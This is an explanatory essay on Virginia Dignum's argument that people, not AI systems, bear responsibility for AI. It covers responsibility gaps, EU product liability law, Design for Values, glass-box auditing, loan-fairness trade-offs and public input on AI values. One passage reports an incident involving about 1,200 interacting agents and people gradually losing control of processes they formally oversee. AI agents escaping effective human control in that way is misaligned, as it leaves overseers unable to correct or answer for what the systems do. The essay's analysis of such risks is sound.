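# Virginia Dignum on human responsibility and the alignment of AI with human values

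## What Dignum means by responsible AI

Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist and professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden. Dignum argues that people and organisations are responsible for what AI systems do, and that the systems cannot be. Dignum uses "responsible AI" to mean people's duty to develop, use and govern AI according to human values. The phrase is easy to misread because "responsible" seems to describe the machine, and Dignum's early papers were not always clear about this.

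Dignum has worked in AI since the 1980s. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Dignum described growing up in Portugal, studying applied mathematics in Lisbon, and taking a second master's degree, in AI, after moving to the Netherlands in 1987. Dignum then spent years doing research at Delft University of Technology, much of it on multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that each act on their own and have to cooperate or compete. The textbook *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out Dignum's case for human responsibility at length. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, Ben Tarnoff (2026) calls Dignum an influential policy intellectual and says Dignum has advised the European Commission and the United Nations, among other bodies. Tarnoff was reviewing *The AI Paradox*, Dignum's book for general readers, which Princeton University Press published in February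 2026.

### Three ways to answer for harm

In everyday speech, "responsible" has several meanings that Dignum's argument needs to distinguish. A person is morally responsible for an action or its outcome when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences, as a minister must to a parliament. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without moral blame.

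Suppose a lamp breaks above a hopper at a flour mill, and a worker sees it happen but says nothing. A splinter of the glass ends up in a bakery's loaf and cuts a customer. In many legal systems the bakery must pay the customer, however careful its staff were, because it made the defective loaf. Its manager must also explain the bakery's checks to a food inspector, who can close the shop. But most of the blame belongs to the mill worker.

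AI adds to the number of parties who might be responsible for harm. In the journal article *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which shares its title with the later textbook, Dignum considers a self-driving car that harms a pedestrian. The blame might fall on the maker of the sensors, the maker of the software that picks the path, the authorities that allowed the car on the road, the owner who adjusted its settings, or the car itself, since it acts on what it has learned. Dignum left it to governments and citizens to decide how the law should assign liability, but wrote that the car "is not accountable, it is an artefact" in *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, a short piece published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

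Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions or values. Technical alignment researchers try to achieve this by training, testing and inspecting models. They often quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that we must be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Dignum opens the textbook with this warning and then asks who "we" are. Dignum's answer includes everyone whom AI affects, directly or indirectly, and those who build, sell and regulate it.

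### Accountability, responsibility, transparency

Dignum first proposed three principles for AI in *Responsible Autonomy* (2017). Researchers commonly described AI systems by their autonomy, their interaction with others and their ability to adapt. Dignum thought that a system with those properties needs matching safeguards, and the 2017 journal article defines them. Accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions to the people they affect. Responsibility concerns the role of people, and requires a chain that links a system's decision to the data behind it and to everyone who contributed. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system decides and learns, and it extends to the governance of its data.

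One of the textbook's examples, a refused mortgage, shows the difference. Accountability requires that the bank can tell the applicant why it refused. Responsibility requires that someone can trace the refusal back to the people who chose the data, bought the system and accepted its output. Transparency requires that an outsider can examine the mechanism and reproduce its result. A bank could publish all its code and still have nobody whose job is to reverse a wrong refusal.

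The 2017 definitions of responsibility also include AI systems' ability to answer for a decision and to identify errors. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum went further and defined responsibility as being in charge of something or being the cause of its success or failure. Under that definition, a learning algorithm that causes a decision it cannot explain counts as "the directly responsible entity". Responsibility in this sense is causal and does not imply blame.

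Dignum rejects that way of speaking in the 2019 textbook. Responsibility "can never lie with the AI system", Dignum writes, because the system is an artefact, and the chain of responsibility has to end with people even when designers cannot foresee the system's behaviour. The best-known formula comes a few pages later, and Yorke-Smith (2020), a computer scientist at Delft, quotes it in a review of the book: responsible AI is "not about the characteristics of AI systems, but about our own ...". Dignum keeps some of the older view, also calling responsible AI a code of behaviour for AI systems, though "most importantly, for us", and giving a chapter to ethical reasoning by machines. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reads Dignum's principle of responsibility as a demand that developers and the organisations using AI take responsibility for their systems. That reading fits Dignum's work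 since 2019 much better than it fits the first papers.

### What designers, deployers and regulators owe

In the preface to the textbook, Dignum writes, "We are all responsible for Responsible AI." Dignum makes this claim specific by asking different things of different people. Without those specifics, it could excuse everyone from responsibility.

Dignum holds designers responsible for their choices. She compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie, because the result depends as much on the ingredients and the baker as on the instructions. For example, a team can gather data that suits the people its system will be used to judge, or download whatever is free. It can test with a range of future users, or pay strangers very little to label examples. Dignum wants designers to make such decisions openly and to record whose values they consulted, using Design for Values, a method for tracing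 stated values to system requirements.

Before any of this, deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, are responsible for the choice to use AI at all. Dignum discusses this choice under the heading "question zero" in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper based on a conference keynote, and words the question as "should AI be used here?" in *Responsible AI* (2026), a set of lecture slides. An organisation that answers yes must then keep the chain of responsibility intact while the system runs. It cannot use the algorithm's complexity as an excuse, because in the slides Dignum calls for accountability for errors in automated decisions however complex the algorithms are.

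Dignum advises regulators not to focus on whether a system is called AI, because if it wrongly identifies someone or denies them access to resources, the wrong is the same either way. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act for defining AI by technique, which invites endless disputes over what counts. Dignum also wants lawmakers to attend to how organisations build and use these systems, and to find out what existing law covers before they add more. In the later slides, Dignum describes this as controlling "organisational actors rather than technological results" and warns regulators against a "legal spaghetti". This is compatible with the earlier advice to focus on outcomes if the outcome shows that something has gone wrong and the organisation must answer for it.

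Other experts divide responsibility in a similar way but assign less of it to the public. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated who should address each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance bodies were rated similarly high. The people affected received 2 to 3 on most. A survey cannot settle a moral question, but these ratings fit poorly with "we are all responsible" unless the shares of responsibility are very unequal.

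Yorke-Smith asks of the textbook's central point, "Who would disagree with this?" The main complaint in the review is that Dignum does not explain in detail how people are to act. Yorke-Smith grants that a book of principles could hardly do so, but thinks case studies would have helped, and doubts that the developers and users it addresses will read an academic book. Dignum's later work answers part of the complaint. The 2022 keynote paper recommends step-by-step impact assessments and describes the Glass Box framework, with which Dignum's group aims to verify that a system adheres to stated values. The slides are more concrete still. For chatbots that people turn to for emotional support, Dignum lists measures that a regulator could check: daily time limits, repeated reminders that the program is not a therapist, a ban on emotional mirroring, and mandatory redirection when a user raises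 self-harm.

In *No, AI will not kill us all*, a September 2026 post on the blog Thinking in Public, Dignum briefly cited three public scandals as failures of the people who deployed software without oversight or any means of redress. Official records document the Dutch scandal in detail.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration runs a scheme that pays working parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks the claims later. The fullest short account of the scheme in English is the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, drew on a Dutch parliamentary inquiry and the national ombudsman's report.

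By 2011 the Administration had introduced a computer system that picked out suspect applications, using a risk model trained on past examples of correct and incorrect claims. Citizenship was one of its many indicators, and the system selected applicants of foreign origin for closer scrutiny. The model derived its patterns from those examples, but the Administration supplied the nationality data and kept using it. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018.

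Officials did the damage with what they called the "all or nothing" approach; selection by the model did not by itself ruin anyone. If parents could not prove some of the hours or their own contribution, the Administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance, sometimes going back five years. In some cases a single year's allowance was about €30,000. After a large fraud ring was discovered in 2013, politicians demanded toughness, and a special team began investigating childcare agencies on the assumption that 80% of recipients were "bad". In its best-known case, the team stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents and found no fraud.

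Almost every check failed. Parliament had passed the law without a workable hardship clause, although the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had warned against this. Parents who wanted an explanation could only ring a call centre, whose staff apparently had internal instructions not to help them. The Administration's chief legal adviser described serious problems in a memo in 2017, but Parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the Administration appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld "all or nothing" until October 2019. Between 2012 and 2019 officials labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence. According to the inquiry's report, 94% of these labels were unjustified because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded their reasons or had never told the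 parents what they were.

Accountability came late and from outside, through lawyers, journalists, the ombudsman and individual members of parliament. On 15 January 2021 the prime minister apologised and the government stepped down. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* ("Decision to impose a fine", 2021). Compensation for parents, a matter of liability, required a separate scheme. Bits of Freedom, a campaign group, reports in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the authority now questions whether dozens of the tax office's other algorithms are lawful. The tax office considers the charge exaggerated.

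Dignum writes that "an automated risk system" wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, which overstates the software's role. In the Venice Commission's account, the model selected whom to examine, while people wrote the law, read it harshly, applied the labels and dismissed the appeals. The case therefore supports Dignum's thesis better than her description does. It also shows a limit to what good design can achieve, since even a fair and fully transparent model would have referred families to officials who reclaimed everything over a missing receipt.

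Dignum's other two examples involve simpler software. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's incomes automatically and issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices. A Royal Commission found that it had caused serious harm, including deaths. The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run its local branches, relying on figures from a defective accounting program that nobody there would challenge. Neither system used machine learning, which supports the advice that regulators should ignore the "AI" label. For the same reason, we can learn little from either case about who should be held responsible when a system does something its makers could not have predicted.

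## Why Dignum holds that machines cannot be responsible

Dignum disagrees with philosophers who think that nobody is to blame when a system that learns does harm its makers did not foresee. Dignum also disagrees with those who would treat the machine itself as a kind of moral agent. Dignum explains why most compactly in *Fear, Futures, Responsibility*, a February 2026 blog post written to restate more carefully an earlier criticism of an interview with the historian Yuval Harari at Davos.

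### The argument step by step

Dignum's post makes six points about public debate but does not lay out a formal argument. In the reconstruction below, Dignum's own words are in quotation marks, and the steps added to connect them are marked "supplied".

1. A being is morally responsible for an action only if it has intentions, understands the consequences and can answer to others for what it did. (Supplied)
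2. AI systems "do not have intentions, goals, or agency". They "do not understand meaning, context, causality, or moral consequence", and they cannot explain their reasoning "in human terms" or take responsibility. (Dignum)
3. AI systems are therefore not morally responsible for what they do. (Supplied here, though Dignum asserts it in the 2019 textbook)
4. AI is "designed, financed, regulated, or not, through human choices". (Dignum)
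5. When something that cannot be responsible causes harm, responsibility falls on the people whose choices gave it the power to do so. (Supplied)
6. Responsibility for what AI systems do therefore stays with people. (Dignum's conclusion, paraphrased)

Most philosophers would accept something like step 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known the likely consequences, and was free to choose. Dignum puts more weight on answering to others and writes that AI systems "do not participate in moral communities".

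The conclusion depends on step 5, which is easy to overlook. Nobody is responsible for a storm, so even if we cannot blame a machine, it doesn't follow that we can blame a person. Dignum replies that AI "is not the weather", because people choose to build it and use it. That makes them responsible for building and using it, but it doesn't settle whether they are also responsible for each thing it then does.

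### Blaming the machine

Dignum also warns about calling AI an actor. Treating it as a historical force "obscures human responsibility", and when people describe it as unstoppable, "accountability diffuses". The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, similarly criticizes public figures who imply that the technology is responsible for what it produces. Creators can dodge responsibility more easily when their systems seem more human.

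According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court in June 2026 rejected the related excuse that Google is not liable for its AI search summaries because users can check them and know not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Even when blame stays with people, it can fall on the wrong ones. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators, such as pilots, who take the blame for systems they barely control while decision-makers higher up escape it. Dignum insists on asking who designed a system and under what incentives, which offers some protection against this.

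The warning is about the effects of a way of speaking, so it cannot show that machines lack what responsibility requires. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gives it a firmer basis. She thinks people may well be able to build machines with the capacities of moral agents, but sees no coherent reason to do so. On this view, society can decide to keep machines out of the role of moral agent, however capable they become.

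### Responsibility without a mind

In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argued that something without mental states can be a moral agent if, at a suitable level of description, it interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own and adapts. Dignum's 2017 principles were a response to these three properties. Floridi and Sanders compare such an agent to a dog. Dogs can do good, as in search and rescue, or damage property, and their owners train or punish them without thinking them morally responsible. Similarly, people can modify or delete a program that behaves badly without first settling which human was at fault.

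This is a weaker sense of "moral agent" than the usual one. It is consistent with step 3, because Floridi and Sanders agree that machines are not responsible. They deny only that we must always find a person who is. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects that their view draws attention away from the people who build and use the machine. Dignum's position is stronger on this point, because deleting a program compensates nobody and someone still has to explain why it was running.

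Corporations are a harder case, because people blame them in the full sense. After an oil spill, the public blames the company as well as its engineers, although a company feels no remorse. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is right, and controls which option it takes.

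Suppose a board of three will launch a drug only if it is both safe and effective. One director thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but ineffective, and the third thinks it is effective but unsafe. If the board votes on each question separately, a majority will find the drug safe and a majority will find it effective, so the board will launch it, even though two of the three directors would have voted against the launch. The decision is the board's and cannot be reduced to what most of its members wanted.

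In 2021 List extended this account to AI, tentatively arguing that AI systems could also be responsible moral agents under certain conditions. List would have regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has accepted liability in advance.

The comparison with companies undermines one of Dignum's reasons, that AI systems do not "experience responsibility, empathy, or accountability". Companies do not experience them either, but they have directors who understand the harm and can explain it to a court, and money to pay fines. Companies can answer to others partly because the law gave them the means, and lawmakers could in principle give machines some of the same means. Dignum therefore has good grounds for saying that today's systems are not responsible, but much weaker grounds for saying that no machine ever could be.

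### Understanding and control

In *The AI Paradox*, Dignum writes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "merely simulate patterns extracted from their training data". Tarnoff replies that AI researchers disagree about what a model is doing when it produces an answer, and about what words such as "reasoning" and "comprehension" mean. Tarnoff does not show that the models understand anything, but if experts disagree, Dignum needs an argument that the models lack understanding.

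Other parts of step 2 are also open to question. Language models routinely explain their answers in plain language, though the explanations may not match how they produced the answers. An AI agent that works through a long task and changes its plan when something fails has a goal, at least in the sense that a chess program has one. Dignum's argument requires a stronger sense of "goal", such as an end that one chooses for oneself.

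Even so, most philosophers agree that current computers are not morally responsible, and not all of their reasons depend on whether computers understand anything. Some point out that a machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Others argue that a machine gets all its capacities from engineering and programming, so it lacks the autonomy that moral agency requires. Step 3 could therefore still hold even if researchers came to agree that language models understand what they write.

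Tarnoff's objection about control is more serious. Dignum argues that because people build AI, they "control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices", and compares today's AI to a car without brakes or seatbelts. But engineers can open up a car and see how it works, while the makers of a language model understand its basic mechanism but cannot say precisely why it gave a particular answer. Tarnoff instead compares AI to Frankenstein's monster, which is man-made but "semi-obedient at best". Control is one of the usual conditions for blaming a person, so Dignum cannot conclude that people are to blame just from the fact that they made the system.

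### Machines that weigh moral consequences

Dignum's early work fits awkwardly with step 2. In *Responsible Autonomy*, a central premise of responsible AI is that engineers should design systems "to consider the moral consequences of" what those systems do. One example is a medicine-dispensing machine that must choose between two patients because it does not have enough for both.

The paper includes a table that assigns responsibility according to how a decision is made. If a person controls the system, the user is responsible. If the environment prevents dilemmas from arising, as on a smart highway that controls the cars, institutions are responsible. If the system does its own moral reasoning, the table assigns both accountability and responsibility to the system. In the conclusion, Dignum nevertheless writes that AI systems are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners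 or users", and soon afterwards that people cannot always direct or predict the consequences of the systems' actions.

Dignum cannot keep all of this, but she could give up the table and still propose building moral reasoning into machines. The philosopher James Moor distinguished between machines that use a model of ethics to calculate the right action and machines that could make and justify moral judgments much as people do. A dispenser that only calculates could rank patients by a rule the hospital chose, and the hospital would be responsible for that rule. This reading also fits the textbook's chapter on ethical reasoning by machines.

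### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create such gaps. Their behaviour changes with experience, so the manufacturer cannot predict it and the operator often cannot intervene.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to autonomous weapons. He imagined one killing soldiers who were surrendering. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and the officer who sent the weapon could not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He and Dignum agree that the machine is not to blame, but Sparrow thinks this is part of what creates the gap in responsibility.

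Responsibility is even harder to assign when harm arises from many interacting agents. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) discusses an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages through shared infrastructure. Fortunato argues that liability rules assume an actor, an action and a harm, and that causes spread over thousands of interactions do not fit that pattern. People can also lose control gradually. Each decision to hand an agent one more task may be sensible, but together they can leave people formally in charge of processes they no longer control. According to an August 2026 article on AIhub, such systems also act faster than human overseers can intervene.

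One reply is to look for blame at an earlier point. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but chose to drink beforehand. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven apply this idea to design, requiring that we be able to trace an outcome back to at least one person who knew enough to answer for the system's behaviour. A company is then to blame, even for a particular harm it did not predict, if it knew that its system could act in harmful and unpredictable ways and released it without good reason or adequate safeguards.

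This works less well for new technology. In 1988 a programmer released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and it spread much faster than the programmer expected. It was unclear whether this was negligence, because hardly anyone had experience with worms. Nobody would accept inexperience as an excuse now. Such gaps shrink as people gain experience, and after the agent incidents of 2026 few developers could claim to be surprised.

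Another reply is to divide the responsibility among the people involved. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a poorly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people too readily accept the involvement of "many hands" as an excuse, and that everyone connected to such a failure should answer for it.

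One objection, given in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that the people who develop an AI system do not form a group that can bear responsibility, because they share only their involvement with a machine and they join, leave and change roles. This is less of a problem for Dignum, because she assigns responsibility mainly to organisations, which persist when staff leave. It is more of a problem when agents from several unrelated companies interact, because no single organisation is responsible for all of them.

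### Liability without fault in the EU

The law can make someone pay for harm even when nobody deserves blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is designed to do this. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

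Several provisions are directly relevant to responsibility gaps. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. They can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the company can rebut the presumption. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them, which avoids much of the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many parties.

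A company still escapes liability under the directive if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which may exclude some of the cases that worried Matthias. The directive covers death, injury, damage to non-professional property and loss of non-professional data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The directive would also have done little for the Dutch parents, who mainly lost money.

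EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany published its new law on 27 October, while Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Claimants need these national laws because they generally cannot rely on a directive itself against a private company.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make other civil claims for harm easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it included a rebuttable presumption of causality and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission withdrew it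 that October.

The dispute has since reopened. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to also cover testing and development. The new Product Liability Directive may not cover harm that an unreleased model causes during a test, because it applies only once a product is on the market or in service. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

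### Legal duties for AI agents

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents. In high-stakes settings such as government, companies would have to design agents that obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law and refuse illegal orders. The agents could have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. If an official ordered the destruction of records that a court had demanded, a human clerk might refuse, if only for fear of prosecution, but an agent designed only to obey would destroy them.

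Dignum would probably object to describing an AI agent as an actor in law. Placing a legal duty on the agent is easier to reconcile with Dignum's view, because a legal duty does not imply moral responsibility. In practice, the duty sets a standard for the people who design and deploy the agent. The agent has no money of its own, so if it broke the law, a person or company would still have to pay compensation. Allen and Gamper's *Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It rejects both legal personality for AI and the idea that AI systems are "mere tools", and argues that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons.

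The proposal therefore supplements Dignum's view as long as people remain liable alongside the agent. It would conflict with her view if a company could defend itself by arguing that only the agent had the duty. It also addresses prevention, which Dignum's argument does not, since knowing who will answer for a crime afterwards does not stop an agent from committing it.

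## Whose values an AI system should reflect

The people responsible for an AI system must still decide what it should do. The usual advice is to align it with human values, but this combines three questions. Suppose a bank wants software to decide who gets a mortgage. Someone must choose which values the software should respect, such as fairness to applicants, their privacy and the safety of the bank's money. Someone must also decide what each value means, because the bank and its applicants may define "fair" differently. And someone must have the authority to decide when they cannot agree. Hardly anyone opposes fairness, so most disputes are about what it means and who decides.

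Dignum has detailed methods for stating values and recording how designers read them, but a much less developed answer on authority.

### Design for Values, step by step

In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum adopts Design for Values, an approach other researchers had developed on the premise that no design is free of values. Before anyone writes code, developers ask the people who will build, use or live with the system what they value and how they rank those values. The ranking matters because, according to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, cultures share most basic values but rank them differently. In Dignum's example, a self-driving car designed to prioritize pleasure will tend to protect its passenger in a dilemma, while one designed to prioritize benevolence may protect pedestrians.

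Developers then choose whether morally difficult decisions will fall to a user, the surroundings or the software. Next, they turn each value into norms, which are rules for what the system must, may or must not do in a given context. They then turn each norm into functions that engineers can build. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), which Dignum co-wrote, gives the example of a bank that wants to respect privacy. Its norm might be to ask applicants only for information they already give the tax agency. The matching function is a check that keeps all other data out of the system.

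Developers also record these links between value, norm and check so that others can inspect them in both directions. The check is there to enforce the norm, and the norm is there to protect privacy. In the other direction, using only tax data "counts as" respecting privacy, though only in this context. An applicant can then object specifically that the software lets in data that the norm forbids, or that the norm is a poor interpretation of privacy.

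Dignum warns against relying on opinion polls to find the right values. In studies of self-driving cars, people chose differently when they imagined themselves as the car's owner than as members of the public. Dignum compares such polls to a Roman emperor interpreting the crowd's wishes at the circus, since a crowd can accept something immoral or reject something moral. Dignum suggests combining a community's values with ethical theory, but disagreement among ethical theories limits how much this helps. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, a theory that judges actions by their consequences favours diverting it to kill one, while a theory based on human rights may forbid diverting it.

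### Checking a system from outside

Auditors often cannot inspect how a system reaches its decisions, because it is too complex or a company keeps it secret. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose placing a "glass box" around such a system, which is a set of limits on its inputs and outputs. In the interpretation stage, people derive these limits from values, as in Design for Values. In the observation stage, they use formal proof, simulation or live monitoring to check whether the system stays within the limits. The same limits can apply to a neural network and to a simple set of rules, so an auditor can compare the two.

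Aler Tubella and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fairness in mortgage lending, which are fairness between the bank and a customer, fairness among customers, and fairness over time. Fairness between the bank and a customer might require the bank to lend whenever the repayments would take less than 30% of the customer's expected income, which an auditor can check from a single application. Fairness among customers might require the same decision for people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000. Checking that requires records of many applicants and much more computing.

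The details of a norm can favour one group over another. If the bank looks at expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs. Limits can also fail when circumstances change. A cap on interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate may work well in ordinary times, but it forces the bank to lend without interest when that rate falls to zero.

Aler Tubella and colleagues want the choice of norms to be explicit, so that people can test one system against several readings of fairness. They do not argue that their own norms are the best ones. The glass box can show only that a system follows the norms someone chose, not that the choice was a good one.

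### Two fair rules for 200 loan applicants

A hypothetical example shows why the choice is hard. Two groups each have 100 loan applicants. In the first group 60 would repay, and in the second 30 would. A lender that knew who would repay could approve only those 90 people, or it could approve 45 people from each group, giving priority to those who would repay.

| | Approve everyone who would repay | Approve 45 in each group |
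|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, first group | 60% | 45% |
| Approval rate, second group | 30% | 45% |
| Good applicants refused | 0 | 15, all in the first group |
| Bad applicants accepted | 0 | 15, all in the second group |

Both rules produce 90 loans, and both have a claim to be fair. Approving everyone who would repay treats all good applicants alike, regardless of group. Approving 45 people in each group gives the groups equal access to credit. However, a good applicant in the first group then has only a 75% chance of a loan, while every good applicant in the second group gets one.

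A more accurate system would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the lender approves, and *f* the share of the others whom it approves. The group's approval rate is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If the lender uses the same *t* and *f* for both groups, their approval rates differ by (0.6 − 0.3)(*t* − *f*), or 0.3(*t* − *f*). The difference is zero only if *t* equals *f*, which means the lender approves applicants who would repay and those who would not at the same rate, as a lottery would. More accurate prediction widens this gap, up to the 30 points in the table.

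In a January 2026 post about *The AI Paradox*, Dignum wrote, "Justice is not a statistical property." She argued that lowering a system's measured bias does not make its results just if the system takes no account of past inequality, the social setting or what people have lived through. The loan figures fit this claim because they do not show why fewer people in the second group would repay. If banks refused for decades to lend in their neighbourhoods, so that families there have few savings, some people will say that lenders should now accept more risk. Others will reply that a loan someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. More data on repayment could inform this dispute, but the people involved would still have to decide what the lender owes and to whom.

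The example also counts against Dignum's remark in *Responsible Autonomy* that designers can combine conflicting values "to reach a win-win situation". No rule here satisfies both readings of fairness unless the lender ignores who can repay. Statistics are still useful for showing the drawbacks of each choice and whom it would affect, even though justice is not a statistical property. The glass box depends on such measurements once people have chosen.

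### The Pope's encyclical on AI

Dignum has questioned who gets a say in documents about AI as well as in the software itself. In May 2026 the Vatican released Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or papal letter on the Church's teaching, about protecting the human person in the time of AI. In the July interview with the Carnegie Council, Dignum said that theologians, a couple of philosophers and the AI company Anthropic had been involved in developing it. Dignum complained that there was "very little space" for civil society, people whom AI harms, or the data workers behind these systems. Dignum also said that Anthropic's part made the encyclical feel "a bit like it was sponsored", but admitted not knowing how the Vatican came to involve the company.

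The complaint is strongest as a criticism of the launch. Dignum's *On Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), posted on the day of the release, criticised a panel of theologians and industry representatives that included no one from civil society or the communities that AI harms. *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026) confirms that Olah was invited to speak at the launch, but that is a much smaller role than helping to write the text. The encyclical does mention data workers, and McKeown's *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* (2026) reports that the theologian Léocadie Lushombo called its concern for digital workers "prophetic". Dignum could fairly answer that writing about workers does not give them a say.

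The Pope and Dignum agree on who should have authority over an AI system's values. The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo's Message in Magnifica Humanitas* quotes the encyclical's warning that a "more moral AI" is not enough if a few people determine its morality.

### Fair procedures under moral disagreement

Some alignment researchers start from the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argued that researchers should look for principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, and that they do not have to discover the true theory of morality.

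Gabriel discusses several ways of finding them. One is to look for values that people already share for different reasons, such as basic human rights. This would rule out refusing applicants a loan because of their religion, but both loan rules would probably pass. Another is to ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". A third is to combine people's actual views by voting or deliberation, which raises questions about who can vote and how to protect minorities.

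Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues later tested the veil in experiments, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). Participants played a tree-harvesting game in which some players had much richer fields than others. They chose whether an AI assistant should raise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off player. People who did not yet know their own field chose to help the worst-off player more often than people who did.

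The loan case is harder to settle from behind the veil. Someone who could turn out to be any of the 200 applicants has a 45% chance of a loan under either rule. If the lender approves everyone who would repay, they will be able to repay any loan they get. If it approves 45 in each group, they have a 37.5% chance of a loan they can repay and a 7.5% chance of one they cannot. A person who cared only about their own prospects would therefore choose the first rule, but one who also wanted to avoid a lasting gap between groups might choose the second.

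Research on pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems reflect many sets of values instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three versions. Asked about assisted dying, a model could set out the range of reasonable views, answer from a perspective the user has chosen, or give each answer about as often as people in some population do. This suits chatbots better than lenders, because a chatbot can describe several views of fairness, but a bank must approve or refuse each applicant, and its rule applies even to people who disagree with it. Someone must also decide which views count as reasonable.

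### Asking the public

AI companies have also asked members of the public what values AI should reflect. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles for training it. Participants used an online platform to propose statements and vote on one another's, submitting 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The platform identified two groups of opinion, and Anthropic kept statements that had enough support in both. It left out statements on disputed questions, such as whether the common good should come before individual liberty.

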